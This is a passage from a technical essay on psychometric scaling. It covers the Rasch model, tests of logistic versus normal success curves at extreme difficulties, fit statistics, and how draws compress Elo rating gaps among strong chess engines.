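The rest takes only a few steps. Choose one item as a reference and write $f(\theta)$ for the log-odds of success on it. The log-odds on any other item differ from $f(\theta)$ by an amount that is the same for all solvers. Call that amount $-b_i$, and

$$\ln\frac{P_i(\theta)}{1-P_i(\theta)}=f(\theta)-b_i$$

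If we call $f(\theta)$ the ability, this is the Rasch model. If items differed in discrimination, each would multiply $f(\theta)$ by a different number, and ability would no longer cancel when we compare two items. A guessing parameter would also prevent it from cancelling.

The proof assumes that one number describes each solver's ability and that, given this number, results on different items are independent. It also requires every probability of success to lie strictly between 0 and 1, so, like conjoint measurement, it excludes problems that no solver could get right.

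Andersen (1977), in *Sufficient Statistics and Latent Trait Models*, derives the same model from raw scores. A score is *sufficient* for ability if, once we know the score, the pattern of right and wrong answers adds no information about ability. Andersen proved that if a most condensed sufficient summary of the answers exists, and is calculated the same way whatever the item difficulties, then it is the number of correct answers. The items must then have logistic curves with equal discrimination.

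The model therefore gives the same ability to two programs that attempt the same items, even if one solves only an open research problem and the other solves only a piece of school algebra. Advocates can answer that such a result is very improbable under the model and should show up as misfit. *Additivity in Psychological Measurement* (Wright, 1985) describes a statistic that is sensitive to such surprises, including lucky guesses and careless mistakes on items far from a solver's level.

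Fischer (1987), in *Applying the Principles of Specific Objectivity and of Generalizability to the Measurement of Change*, shows that specific objectivity by itself leads only to additivity. The logistic form follows when one also assumes that the data are independent right-or-wrong trials. In *Derivations of the Rasch Model* (1995), Fischer concludes that the sufficiency of the raw score, and the estimation methods that go with it, are unique to the Rasch model "within a certain framework".

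The main theorem in *On Specific Objectivity* concerns only additivity. It applies when a single number describes each solver, each item and each outcome, and a smooth function links them. Items can then be compared independently of the solver exactly when the three kinds of number can be rescaled so that the relation becomes a sum. These rescalings are unique except for the choice of zero and unit. Rasch's example is a fixed amount of gas, whose pressure is proportional to its temperature divided by its volume. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication and division into addition and subtraction.

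Rasch's argument makes a weaker case for the logistic curve in particular when the solvers are programs rather than people. Suppose success follows the normal curve, so that $P=\Phi(\theta-b)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If we know a solver's exact success rates on items $i$ and $j$, we can apply $\Phi^{-1}$ to each rate and subtract the second result from the first. This gives $b_j-b_i$ for every solver, so the normal curve also satisfies Rasch's theorem if we treat the success rate as the outcome. It fails only when the rates are unknown and each solver has made a single attempt at each item, because ability then does not cancel from the counts. People are usually tested this way, but a program's success rates can be estimated from repeated runs.

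None of these results shows that solvers' responses fit the model. Wright and Linacre (1989), in *Observations are Always Ordinal; Measurements, however, Must be Interval*, call the model the only possible way to turn counts into linear measures, but they also say analysts must recheck the fit each time they test new people.

### What happens when machines replace people

Rasch called this objectivity "specific" because comparisons are objective only within a *frame of reference*, meaning a stated set of solvers, a stated set of items and the possible outcomes. *On Specific Objectivity* calls it "not an absolute concept". Rasch describes how physicists could have arrived at the gas law by testing it first at one volume, then at other volumes, then with other amounts of gas and finally with other gases. They would have needed new experiments at each step. He warns that a relationship may change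 its character completely when a factor that the experimenter had held constant takes a new value.

Going from human solvers to machines changes a factor of this kind. Suppose the Rasch model fits humans, with log-odds of $\theta-b$, and that machines have twice the discrimination, so that their log-odds are $2(\theta-b)$. Take two items that are one logit apart for humans. Among humans who get exactly one of them right, 73% get the easier one. Among machines, 88% do, which is a gap of two logits. Each group fits a Rasch model perfectly when analysed alone, so checking the fit within each group would not reveal the discrepancy. If an analyst pools equal numbers of humans and machines that got exactly one item right, the gap comes out at 1.4 logits. A different mixture would give a different number, so the comparison depends on the choice of solvers, which Rasch wanted to rule out.

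A scale that runs past the human range can hide the change of unit. For example, four items might have difficulties of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in human logits. Human responses give estimates of one logit for each of the first two gaps. Only machines solve the fourth item, so the last gap is estimated from machine responses, which give two logits. The last gap then looks twice as large as the others, although all three are equal in human logits.

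*The Length of a Logit* (Linacre and Wright, 1989) discusses this problem for human tests. Linacre and Wright write that all logits are equal in terms of odds, but that a logit need not represent the same distance along the underlying variable in two different experiments. In their example, a panel of judges rates performances. More discriminating judges rate the same performances more consistently, which puts more logits between one level of performance and the next. Machines whose results vary less from one attempt to the next would likewise put more logits between two items.

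Linacre and Wright's remedy is to rescale. An analyst calculates the standard deviation of the shared items' measures on each test, then adjusts one test's unit by the ratio of the two. In the example, items that both humans and machines sometimes solve would be spread twice as widely in the machine results, so halving the machine logits would restore the human unit.

Above the human range, this works only if the ratio stays at two. Results from machines of different strengths can show whether the machines' own unit stays constant as items get harder, but checking its ratio to the human unit requires human successes. Rescaling also works only if the ratio is the same for every pair of shared items. If two pairs are each one logit apart for humans, but one is two logits apart for machines and the other half a logit, no single factor converts the units. Researchers have fitted Rasch scales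 to both humans and language models, and these can be used to compare the two in this respect.

A thermometer does not have this difficulty, since any accurate thermometer gives the same Celsius value. In *Objectivity*, Stenner calls this general objectivity and attributes it entirely to the quality of the theory behind the instrument. A comparable theory of problems would predict an item's difficulty from its content, without anyone having to solve it. Researchers would still have to confirm its predictions on very hard items before relying on them there.

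### Lord's objection

One can stretch the ability scale in some places, squeeze it in others and redraw the success curves to match, without changing the model's predictions. The American psychometrician Frederic Lord raised this difficulty, which applies even to a single group of solvers whose results fit the model perfectly. The rescaled chess ratings, which predicted every game as well as the originals did, are an example.

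For example, cubing the values moves solvers at 1, 2 and 3 to 1, 8 and 27. Items at 1, 2 and 3 move the same way if an item's position is the ability that gives a 50% chance of success on it. The new curve takes the cube root of each value before applying the Rasch formula, so every solver keeps the same chance of success on every item.

Van der Linden (1993), in *Measurement Scale in the Rasch Model*, concludes from this that the ability scale is only ordinal. He judges a scale by the widest class of changes that leave the model's fit intact, and here that class includes every change that preserves order. The uniqueness proof allows the same freedom because it does not specify $f(\theta)$. Douglas and Wright acknowledge that any well-behaved function would do and that the usual practice is to replace $f(\theta)$ with plain ability.

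The Rasch school replies that the cubed numbers no longer work as measurements. The gap from 1 to 8 is 7 and the gap from 8 to 27 is 19, yet both correspond to odds of 2.7 to 1. So the difference between two positions gives the odds only if one also knows where on the scale it lies. Wright appeals to the psychometrician Louis Thurstone, who in 1931 defined a unit of measurement as a process that one can repeat without modification in different parts of the scale. Wright considers comparing solvers by counting the items that only one of them gets right to be such a process, and the same reasoning applies to comparing items.

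Wright and Linacre apply the same standard to clock time. They argue that the number of seconds a patient takes to cross a room is not automatically a linear measure of mobility, and that one would have to construct such a measure from the times of many patients over many distances. On this view, there is no special reason to treat hours of work as the true scale of difficulty either.

The reply succeeds for gaps in log-odds. If two pairs of items both divide solvers 73 to 27, no renumbering changes that, because the counts stay the same. But the reply does not show that the two gaps are equal amounts of some skill behind the results. *Measurement and Mind* (2024) likewise holds that Rasch scaling gives an interval scale for the numbers, but only an order for the mental attribute they stand for.

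Thurstone's criterion also limits the range of difficulty over which the reply holds. Above the hardest pair of items that solvers' results can distinguish by difficulty, the process cannot be repeated, so the Rasch school has no more reason than Lord to prefer one spacing of the items to another.

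## Tests of the logistic curve at extreme success rates

Converting success rates into logits stretches the ends of the scale. A fall in the success rate from 50% to 40% adds 0.4 logits to an item's difficulty, while a fall from 11% to 1% adds 2.5. *Examining Exams Using Rasch Models and Assessment of Measurement Invariance* (2024) describes this effect in a basic mathematics exam, where the logistic scale makes the hardest and easiest questions stand out more. A normal curve stretches the ends less. Determining which curve real solvers follow at such low rates requires data, but a success rate near zero yields very few successes to examine.

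### Where the logistic and normal curves part

Dividing the gap between ability and difficulty by 1.702 puts the normal curve in units close to logits:

$$P=\Phi\left(\frac{\theta-b}{1.702}\right)$$

With this factor, the two curves never differ by more than one percentage point. That difference is small when the success rate is 50% but large when it is below 2%.

| Ability minus difficulty, in logits | Success rate, logistic | Success rate, normal | Attempts to expect five successes, logistic | Attempts to expect five successes, normal |
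|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 28% | 19 | 18 |
| −2 | 12% | 12% | 42 | 42 |
| −4 | 1.8% | 0.9% | 280 | 530 |
| −6 | 0.25% | 0.02% | 2,000 | 24,000 |
| −8 | 0.03% | 0.0001% | 15,000 | 3.8 million |

Counting successes on a very hard item can't show which curve is right, because the item's difficulty isn't known in advance. If solvers succeed in 5 of 2,000 attempts, the item is 6 logits above them on the logistic curve and 4.8 above them on the normal curve, and both curves fit the result perfectly.

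Testing the curve requires a second group of solvers whose lead over the first is known from easier items, where the two curves agree. If the second group is one logit stronger, the logistic curve predicts a 0.67% success rate on the hard item and the normal curve predicts 1.3%, or about 13 and 26 successes in 2,000 attempts. That difference is not decisive, because both predictions depend on the weaker group's five successes, which could easily have been three or eight. With 20,000 attempts by each group, the predictions would be about four standard errors apart.

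Accidental successes make the test harder still. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds because a marker accepts a wrong answer, the rates at −8 logits become about 0.13% and 0.10%, and most of the successes carry no information about ability. (Wrong answer keys do similar damage at the other end, where they cap the scores of strong solvers.)

The logistic and normal curves also give different results when advantages are combined. Labelle (2016), in *Elo Win Probability Calculator*, asks how often player A beats player C in a game without draws if A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time. On the logistic curve, the odds of 4 to 1 multiply to 16 to 1, which gives 94.1%. On the normal curve, the answer is 95.4%. The difference in predicted upsets is larger with five players, each of whom beats the next 80% of the time. The weakest beats the strongest about once in 257 games on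 the logistic curve and once in 2,600 on the normal curve.

Labelle gives a justification for each answer. Suppose each game is really a long match between the players, consisting of many small contests, and whoever wins the most contests wins the game. If A has a tiny edge over B in each contest and B has the same edge over C, A's edge over C is about twice as large. A match long enough to turn the single edge into an 80% chance of winning turns the double edge into 95.4%, as on the normal curve. But if the players continue until one of them leads by a fixed number of contests, the logistic curve fits exactly. In that format, a player who wins each contest with probability $p$ wins a match to a lead of $n$ with odds of

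$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{n}$$

so the log-odds of winning the match are $n$ times the log-odds of winning one contest.

The right curve therefore depends on how smaller events combine to produce a result, so changing the rules can change the curve. If single sets in tennis follow the logistic curve, best-of-three matches do not. Labelle calculates that a small rating gap for sets becomes 1.5 times as large for matches. The multiplier rises with the gap and approaches 2 for very unequal players, so no rescaling of the ratings makes the logistic formula exact for three or more players of different strengths. Labelle reports that many people find the logistic curve works better in practice, but does not claim to know which curve to use.

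### What the standard tests of fit can detect

Rasch analysts have other ways to check their model. One of the best known is a likelihood-ratio test that Erling Andersen published in 1973. It uses the property that ability cancels when the analyst takes each solver's total score as given. The test works in four steps:

1. Estimate the item difficulties from all solvers together, and calculate how probable the observed patterns of answers are under those estimates, given the total scores. Call this likelihood $L$.
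2. Divide the solvers into groups, usually by total score, and estimate the difficulties afresh in each group. Call the resulting likelihoods $L_1$, $L_2$ and so on.
3. Calculate $Z=2\left(\sum_g \ln L_g-\ln L\right)$. Separate estimates always fit at least as well as shared ones, so $Z$ is never negative.
4. Compare $Z$ with the chi-squared distribution with $(G-1)(k-1)$ degrees of freedom, where $G$ is the number of groups and $k$ the number of items. A large value means that difficulties differ between weak and strong solvers by more than chance would explain.

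Suppose two groups answer the same two items, and each group contains 100 solvers who get exactly one item right. In the weaker group, 73 of these solvers get the easier item right, and in the stronger group 88 do. The difficulty gap between the items is then 1.0 logits in the weaker group and 2.0 in the stronger. $Z$ is 7.3, above the 5% threshold of 3.8, so the test rejects the Rasch model.

If two items are six logits apart and each group has 400 usable results, the model predicts that about one solver in each group will get only the harder item right. If one group has one such solver and the other has three, the two estimates of the gap differ by 1.1 logits, slightly more than before, but $Z$ is only about 1.0. Analysts usually leave out an item that nobody in one of the groups solved, because it has no finite difficulty estimate in that group, so the hardest items drop out of the test.

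The test can also miss a single bad item in a long exam. With 30 items and two groups, the threshold for $Z$ is about 43, because the test allows for chance differences in 29 difficulties at once. A misfit on one item that adds 7.3 to $Z$ would probably go unnoticed.

*Outfit* and *infit* examine one item at a time. For each solver $s$, let $x_s$ be 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and let $P_s$ be the success rate that the fitted model predicts. For $N$ solvers,

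$$\text{outfit}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_s\frac{(x_s-P_s)^2}{P_s(1-P_s)}\qquad\qquad \text{infit}=\frac{\sum_s (x_s-P_s)^2}{\sum_s P_s(1-P_s)}$$

Outfit and infit both measure the squared differences between actual and predicted results relative to the size the model expects, so both should be near 1 if the model fits. Analysts commonly accept values from 0.7 to 1.3. Outfit divides each solver's squared difference by its expected size and then averages the results equally, so an unlikely success counts heavily. Infit gives more weight to solvers whose ability is close to the item's difficulty.

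If all the solvers have the same ability, both statistics equal exactly 1 whatever the true curve is, because the analyst chooses the difficulty to match the observed success rate. The statistics can therefore only detect whether the successes are distributed across ability levels as the model predicts. Suppose 500 solvers of ability 0 and 500 of ability 2 attempt an item and ten of them succeed. Under the Rasch model, the item's difficulty is 6.0 logits and the expected number of successes from the weaker group is 1.2. The table gives both statistics for four possible results.

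| Successes by weaker solvers, out of ten | Outfit | Infit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.28 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.64 | 1.01 |

Infit hardly changes on an item that almost everyone fails. The squared residual is close to 1 for each success and close to 0 for each failure, so the sum is roughly the number of successes, which the model has already matched. Outfit is too sensitive, because each success by a weaker solver adds about 413 to its sum, compared with 56 for a stronger solver. One lucky answer can therefore push a good item out of the accepted range.

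Outfit is no better at distinguishing the two curves. If the true curve is normal, the weaker group should average about 0.3 successes out of the ten, so it will most likely have none. But it also has none in more than a quarter of samples from the logistic curve.

### Bayesian checks of the ordering conditions

A different kind of test uses the conjoint axioms to check whether ability and difficulty add, without assuming a logistic curve. In 1979, Perline and colleagues counted violations of double cancellation but couldn't tell which were due to chance. George Karabatsos proposed a solution in 2001, and Heene, Kyngdon and Sckopke (2016) describe it in detail in *Detecting Violations of Unidimensionality by Order-Restricted Inference Methods*.

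The analyst starts with a table of success counts, with a row for each group of people and a column for each item. Each cell has an unknown true success rate, and the analyst assumes that these rates obey the ordering conditions. A computer begins with random rates that meet the conditions. For each cell in turn, it draws a new rate between the limits set by the neighbouring cells. It keeps the new rate if it fits the cell's counts better than the old one, and otherwise keeps it with a probability equal to the ratio of the new rate's likelihood to the old one's. After many rounds, the rates the computer has held show which values are compatible with both the counts and the required order.

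The procedure, as Heene and colleagues describe it, fixes the order of certain diagonal pairs of cells in advance, although double cancellation requires an order there only if its premises hold. Domingue (2014) corrected this in *Evaluating the Equal-Interval Hypothesis with Test Score Scales*. His version draws random sets of three score groups and three items, and counts a violation when a cell's observed success rate falls outside the central 95% of the values that the conditions allow.

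Domingue tried this on simulated exams with 15,000 people and 45 items, checking 5,000 random sets in each. He then applied it to a reading assessment designed to have equal intervals. *Applying Bayesian checks of cancellation axioms for interval scaling in limited samples* (Student and Read, 2025) recounts that the violation rate in the reading data was more than twice the rate in comparable data simulated from the Rasch model. With a sample that large, chance is an unlikely explanation. Domingue's earlier dissertation, also titled *Evaluating the Equal-Interval Hypothesis with Test Score Scales* (2012), had also found that a test scale that seemed to pass Karabatsos's check failed the improved one.

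To find out whether the method also works for smaller samples, Student and Read simulated about 2,400 data sets with 250 or 1,000 people and 20 or 50 items. In some, all items had the same discrimination, as the Rasch model requires. In others, discriminations ranged from 0.8 to 1.2 or from 0.5 to 1.7. Even when the Rasch model was true, the average violation rate ran from 3% to 20%, depending on the number of people and the number and spread of the items, so a violation rate is hard to interpret on its own.

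Their remedy is to fit the Rasch model to the real data, simulate 100 new data sets from the fitted model and compare violation rates. They reject equal intervals if the real rate exceeds 95% of the simulated ones. They tried this on exams with 50 items:

| People | Rejected when the Rasch model was true | Rejected when discriminations ranged from 0.5 to 1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 2% | 6% |
| 1,000 | 3% | 97% |

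They then tested 1,000 students' answers to 24 mathematics questions from the Swedish Scholastic Aptitude Test, a university entrance exam. The data failed the test because their violation rate was 8.1%, above the highest of the 100 simulated rates, 6.9%. Yet infit ranged from 0.85 to 1.20 and outfit from 0.81 to 1.24, well inside the usual limits. Heene and colleagues cite other studies in which response data violated the conjoint axioms even though the Rasch model may have fitted them. An acceptable infit or outfit is therefore poor evidence of equal intervals, even in the middle of the scale.

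These tests provide less evidence about very hard items. The fitted difficulties in the Swedish exam had a standard deviation of only about 0.6 logits, so few if any of its questions were more than two logits above the average student's ability. In the simulations with the widest spread, the hardest of 50 items was typically about 2.7 logits above the average solver, who would still get it right 6% of the time. In the software manual, *Implementation of a Method to Check the Cancellation Axioms*, Domingue explains that the weighted average of violations counts each ability level in proportion to the number of people in it, so sparse groups have little influence. If ten people attempt an item and all fail, any true success rate up to 26% remains plausible, so a zero in a group that small can rarely count as a violation.

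Double cancellation is one of a hierarchy of cancellation conditions, and data can satisfy it but violate a higher one. Karabatsos (2017), in *On Bayesian Testing of Additive Conjoint Measurement Axioms Using Synthetic Likelihood*, introduced a single test of the whole hierarchy. Passing it would be stronger evidence that ability and difficulty combine additively than satisfying double cancellation alone, but it would not be evidence that the curve is logistic.

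The logit scale may not be the one closest to having equal intervals. Dimitrov proposed delta scoring, which weights each answer by the item's expected difficulty, and reports that the resulting scale does better than the logit scale on criteria of intervalness. This result only compares the two scales, so the delta scale may still not have equal intervals.

### An item that takes ten steps

Many hard problems consist of several parts, and a solver who fails one part fails the problem. Suppose an item has ten steps. On each step the solver succeeds with a probability that follows the logistic curve, the steps are independent, and all ten must succeed. If the solver's margin on each step, meaning ability minus the step's difficulty, is $m$ logits, the chance of solving the whole item is

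$$P=\left(\frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}\right)^{10}$$

| Margin on each step | Success on one step | Success on the whole item | Logit of full success | Drop from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 62% | 0.47 | |
| 2 | 88% | 28% | −0.94 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 73% | 4.4% | −3.09 | 2.15 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.1% | −6.93 | 3.84 |
| −1 | 27% | 0.0002% | −13.13 | 6.20 |

Each row lowers the margin by the same amount, but the success rate falls by more logits each time. The drop per unit of margin approaches ten logits for very weak solvers, since each of the ten steps loses one, and one logit for very strong solvers. The curve is therefore asymmetric, unlike the logistic and normal curves.

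This is hard to detect from moderate success rates. An analyst who draws a straight line through the logits at margins 3 and 1 would predict a 21% success rate at margin 2, where the true rate is 28%. With 50 attempts, chance could easily hide that difference. At margin −1, the same line predicts one success in about 800 attempts, while the true rate is one in 500,000. Long proofs may have this structure, and so may the long tasks that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fits with logistic curves.

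The psychometrician Fumiko Samejima put the exponent into a general model, the *logistic positive exponent model*:

$$P=\left(\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}\right)^{\xi}$$

Here $a$ is the discrimination and $\xi$ is any positive number. Setting $\xi=1$ gives the ordinary logistic curve, and the ten-step item has $\xi=10$. The analyst estimates $\xi$ from the data, so it need not be a whole number or correspond to visible steps.

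If every item had the same exponent, an additive scale would still exist, with this curve in place of the logistic one. But an additive scale can fail to exist when items differ in their number of steps. If the ten-step item has all its steps at difficulty 0 and a single-step item has difficulty 3, a solver of ability 1 solves the ten-step item 4% of the time and the single-step item 12% of the time. A solver of ability 4 solves them 83% and 73% of the time. The ten-step item is therefore harder than the single-step item for the first solver but easier for the second. This reversal violates independence, so no additive scale fits the results.

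Requiring more steps can make the lower end of the curve steeper, but offering alternative routes to a solution need not. If an item can be solved by any one of ten routes, a weak solver's chance is roughly ten times the chance on one route, and each unit of ability still multiplies the odds by about 2.72, as on the logistic curve. An item that requires one rare insight, which could come in several ways, may therefore follow the logistic curve at low success rates much better than a long calculation does.

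Asymmetry also distorts measures of growth. Read from the bottom up, the table shows the progress of a solver whose ability rises by one unit a year. Measured in logits on the same item, the yearly gains are 6.20, 3.84, 2.15 and 1.41, so steady improvement looks like a sharp slowdown. Daniel Bolt, Sien Deng and Sora Lee studied a related problem in school testing in 2014. When they simulated pupils' answers from Samejima's model and analysed them with standard logistic models, growth appeared to slow from grade to grade although it had not. The logistic models' misfit was small enough to seem negligible.

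Other departures from the Rasch model can distort the scale in the opposite direction. If a solver can guess the right answer a quarter of the time, raising its ability from 4 logits below an item's difficulty to 3 below increases the success rate only from 26% to 29%, so a gain of 1 logit looks like a gain of 0.1. Domingue's dissertation likewise found that Rasch estimates from certain non-Rasch data bunch together at lower abilities, but this distortion had only small effects in its simulations of schools and teaching programmes.

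Ballou (2009), in *Test Scaling and Value-Added Measurement*, explains that if the units of a test scale are unequal, comparisons between teachers whose pupils started at different levels depend on an arbitrary choice of scale.

### Large rating gaps in chess

Chess has records of millions of games, including many between players of very different strength. Berg's *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* uses such records to check the logistic Elo formula. The main database contains about 2.1 million tournament games since 1990 between players rated at least 2000. For each game, Berg subtracted the formula's expected score for White from White's actual score, then fitted a straight-line relation between this error and the players' ratings.

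White scored on average 4.1 percentage points more than predicted, or about 35 Elo points, as expected, since the formula ignores who moves first. But the error changed with the rating gap. When White was 417 points stronger, the fitted line exactly matched the formula's prediction of 92%, with no bonus for moving first. When White was 417 points weaker, the line was about 8 percentage points above the prediction. Averaged over the two colours, the stronger player scores about 88%, which the formula would predict for a lead of only 340 points.

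Rating errors could explain this underdog advantage even if the logistic curve is correct. A player with an unusually high rating is more likely to be overrated than underrated, so the true gap in a mismatched game is, on average, smaller than the gap in ratings. Labelle notes a similar effect in Go, where errors in players' ratings flatten the observed curve. If such errors made up about a fifth of the variance in rating gaps, they could account for the whole difference between 417 and 340 points.

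Berg repeated the analysis with nearly 100,000 games between chess engines rated above 2900, from 88 programs in more than 700 versions. White's average advantage was similar, at 5.1 percentage points, but the effect of the rating gap was reversed, with the stronger engine doing better than the formula predicted. Berg estimates that an engine rated 3400 playing White against one rated 3200 has an extra advantage equivalent to 119 Elo points. Without the average benefit of the white pieces, the stronger engine would score about 81%, which corresponds to a lead of about 250 points. The formula predicts 76% for the actual lead of 200 points.

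Replacing the logistic curve with the normal one would not correct this error. The two curves are close together at a lead of 200 points, which is only 1.15 logits, and the normal curve predicts 75%. A steeper curve would fit better, which means that a rating point in the engine list changes the odds by more than the formula assumes, whereas a point in the human list changes them by less. Each list could still have equal intervals, but 100 points would not represent the same advantage in both.

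Neither analysis examines the ends of the curve closely. A straight line fitted to the errors mostly reflects the more common, moderate rating gaps, and Berg notes that the very best players seldom enter open tournaments where they could meet much weaker opponents. At a lead of 800 points, the logistic curve gives the weaker player an expected score of 1.0% and the normal curve gives 0.3%. The logistic curve gives 0.3% at a lead of about 990 points, so a 190-point error in the rating gap would make one curve look like the other.

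## Draws and shrinking rating gaps among near-perfect players

The Rasch model allows two results, right and wrong, but chess also allows draws, which are the usual result between the strongest players. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), which used the self-taught program AlphaZero to study chess variants, describes a widely held hypothesis that a chess game ends in a draw if neither side makes a mistake. If this is true, games between near-perfect players should nearly always be drawn, even when one player makes far fewer mistakes than the other.

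The Elo system counts a draw as half a win. As draws become more common, the rating gap between two players shrinks, even if the stronger one keeps winning the same share of the games that aren't drawn.

### How draws shrink an Elo gap

Suppose the stronger of two players wins three decisive games for every one it loses, and a share $d$ of all their games ends in a draw. Its expected score is

$$E=\tfrac34(1-d)+\tfrac12 d=\tfrac12+\tfrac14(1-d)$$

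and the Elo formula turns this score into a rating gap:

| Draws | Wins | Losses | Expected score | Elo gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75% | 25% | 75% | 191 |
| 50% | 37.5% | 12.5% | 62.5% | 89 |
| 90% | 7.5% | 2.5% | 52.5% | 17 |
| 98% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 50.5% | 3.5 |

This shrinkage is *draw compression*. Above 90% draws, the rating gap is almost proportional to the share of decisive games. A player who draws 90% of its games against an opponent and wins the rest leads by only 35 rating points, and at 98% draws the lead is 7.

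Draws shrink the measurement error along with the rating gap, so they don't make it harder to tell who is better. In 1,000 games with 98% draws, the stronger player should win about 15 and lose about 5. This gives an Elo gap of 3.5 points with a standard error of about 1.6. If we ignore the draws, the gap is 191 points with a standard error of about 90. In both cases the gap is a little over two standard errors.

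Stronger players draw more often, which compresses the rating gaps between them more, so the unit is not constant along the scale. If every pair of players drew equally often, compression would be little more than a change of unit.

### Draw rates and the value of thinking time

Draws among engines become more common when they have longer to think. Uski's *Rating calculations and different time controls* reports that the draw rate on CEGT, a rating list for chess engines, was 31% when engines had 4 minutes for 40 moves, 38% at 20 minutes and 48% at 120 minutes. In reply, H. G. Muller estimates that an engine scoring 60% in fast games, with 30% draws, would score only about 55% against the same opponent in slow games, with 60% draws. That would cut its lead from 70 Elo points to about 35.

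Extra thinking time is also an advantage of known size. A tester can match an engine against a copy of itself that has half as long to think, then repeat the match at slower speeds. *Doubling of time control*, a thread on the TalkChess forum, reports such a test of Komodo 9.3, using 3,000 games and 1,500 opening positions. Eight successive doublings of thinking time added 144, 133, 112, 101, 93, 73, 59 and 51 points.

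In October 2021 the computer-chess site rebel13.nl published a comparison of 11 engines, based on 35,750 games by its own count. Doubling the time per move from one second to two gained 121 points for Fruit 2.1, an engine rated about 2700, and 38 points for Stockfish 14, rated about 3700. Fruit drew 39% of these games and Stockfish 84%. The next three doublings gained 114, 124 and 112 points for Fruit but only 35, 15 and 24 for Stockfish, whose draw rate rose to 89%.

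Stockfish at one second per move was far from perfect, since a copy with 16 times as long per move scored 66.8% against it. The site mentions a prediction from the 1990s that all games would be drawn once engines searched 14 plies (half-moves) ahead. By 2021, Stockfish averaged more than 28 plies on a single processor core, and it still lost games.

The advantage of moving first also shrinks. In a chess variant where pawns may move only one square at a time, AlphaZero playing itself scored 51.6% with White at one second per move and 50.3% at one minute, so White's advantage fell from 11 Elo points to 2.

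Draws are even more common in correspondence chess, because players may consult engines and take days over a move. A user in *ELO rating*, a forum discussion on the chess site Lichess, reports that the 33rd world championship of the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF), which began in 2022, produced 126 draws and no decisive games. The same post reports 136 draws and one decisive game for the 2024 Candidates tournament. These counts come from the forum user, not from ICCF.

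Even after 126 draws in a row, the true rate of decisive games could be as high as about 2.4%. If the better player won all the decisive games, its lead would be 8 Elo points.

### How models treat a drawn game

Statisticians have several ways to include draws in a paired-comparison model, and they disagree about what a draw implies. In 1967 Rao and Kupper treated it as a result too close to call. *Tractable Ridge Regression for Paired Comparisons* (2024) describes the general idea. Each game has an unseen margin, which varies by chance around the gap in strength, and a player wins only if the margin in its favour exceeds a threshold. If $g$ is the gap in logits and $\gamma$ the threshold, Rao and Kupper's formulas become

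$$P(\text{win})=\frac{1}{1+e^{\gamma-g}}\qquad\qquad P(\text{loss})=\frac{1}{1+e^{\gamma+g}}$$

and the remaining games are draws. Raising the threshold removes more of the weaker player's wins than of the stronger player's, in proportion. With a gap of 1.1 logits, the stronger player wins 3 games for each loss if there are no draws, 5 if equal players would draw half their games, and 7.9 if they would draw 90%. The limit is 9.

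Roger Davidson's model of 1970 keeps the ratio of wins to losses fixed. For players A and B, it sets the chances of a win for A, a draw and a win for B in the proportions

$$e^{\theta_A}\ :\ \nu\, e^{(\theta_A+\theta_B)/2}\ :\ e^{\theta_B}$$

where $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the players' strengths and $\nu$ controls how common draws are. The ratio of wins to losses is $e^{\theta_A-\theta_B}$ whatever the value of $\nu$, so if there are only two players, the number of draws has no effect on the estimated gap between them.

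Edwards (2025), in *Drawn Games and Tied Pools*, illustrates the consequence with two 72-game matches, each won by 48 points to 24. The first has no draws, and Davidson's model estimates that the winner is twice as strong as the loser, a gap of 120 Elo points. In the second, the winner has 32 wins, 32 draws and 8 losses, and the estimate is four times as strong, or 241 points. The statistician H. A. David had questioned this feature, and Edwards also finds it undesirable, because many draws suggest that the players are close in strength. Edwards proposes estimating strengths from the scores, with each draw as half a point, and only then estimating how prone the players are to draw. On this view, a rating system should produce draw compression.

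The rebel13.nl results show how much the choice affects the rating gap. An engine's score and draw rate determine how many games it won and lost, which is enough to calculate the gap each way. The table gives the gaps in Elo points for six of the engines, each playing at two seconds per move against itself at one second.

| Engine | Approximate rating | Draws | Gap, draws as half a win | Gap, Davidson | Gap, Rao and Kupper |
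|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit 2.1 | 2700 | 39% | 121 | 220 | 160 |
| Wasp 1.02 | 2900 | 46% | 120 | 260 | 170 |
| Clover 2.4 | 3200 | 58% | 112 | 350 | 210 |
| Stockfish 11 | 3500 | 65% | 88 | 320 | 180 |
| Dragon 2.0 | 3600 | 73% | 68 | 330 | 180 |
| Stockfish 14 | 3700 | 84% | 38 | 290 | 150 |

Between Fruit and Stockfish 14, the value of a doubling falls by two thirds when draws count as half a win. It rises by about 30% under Davidson's model and hardly changes under Rao and Kupper's. Some rows appear to include only about 20 losses, so their Davidson gaps could easily be wrong by 40 points. These small samples don't explain why the three methods disagree, since all three columns come from the same games.

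Testing which treatment of draws is right requires results among at least three players. If A beats B by 3 to 1 in decisive games and B beats C by 3 to 1, Davidson's model predicts that A will beat C by 9 to 1 in decisive games. Edwards's alternative multiplies the score ratios instead, and Edwards notes that data could in principle decide between the two.

Stockfish 14's matches at 2, 4 and 8 seconds per move allow a rough test of whether rating gaps add up. Adding the gap between 2 and 4 seconds to the gap between 4 and 8 predicts a gap between 2 and 8 seconds of 51 points if draws count as half a win, 388 under Davidson's model and 207 under Rao and Kupper's. The direct match gives 46, 368 and 197. All three treatments of draws pass the test because the steps are too short and the losses too few to distinguish them.

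*Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm* (2019) and Szczecinski and Tihon's *Simplified Kalman filter for on-line rating* (2023) both show that Elo's half-point rule matches Davidson's model, apart from a change of unit, when the draw parameter $\nu$ is 2. At that value, equal players draw half their games. If they draw 90% instead, $\nu$ is 18, and the Elo gaps from A to B and from B to C no longer sum to the gap from A to C. The Elo and Davidson scales should then diverge over longer distances.

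If six players are ranked so that each beats the next by 3 to 1 in decisive games, then with $\nu=18$ neighbours are about 20 Elo points apart, and the five gaps add up to 99 points. But the first player's score against the last corresponds to a gap of 173 points, because draws become rarer in mismatches. In Berg's engine data, the stronger engine also does better than the Elo formula predicts from its rating lead, and draws may be part of the reason.

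### When draws depend on strength

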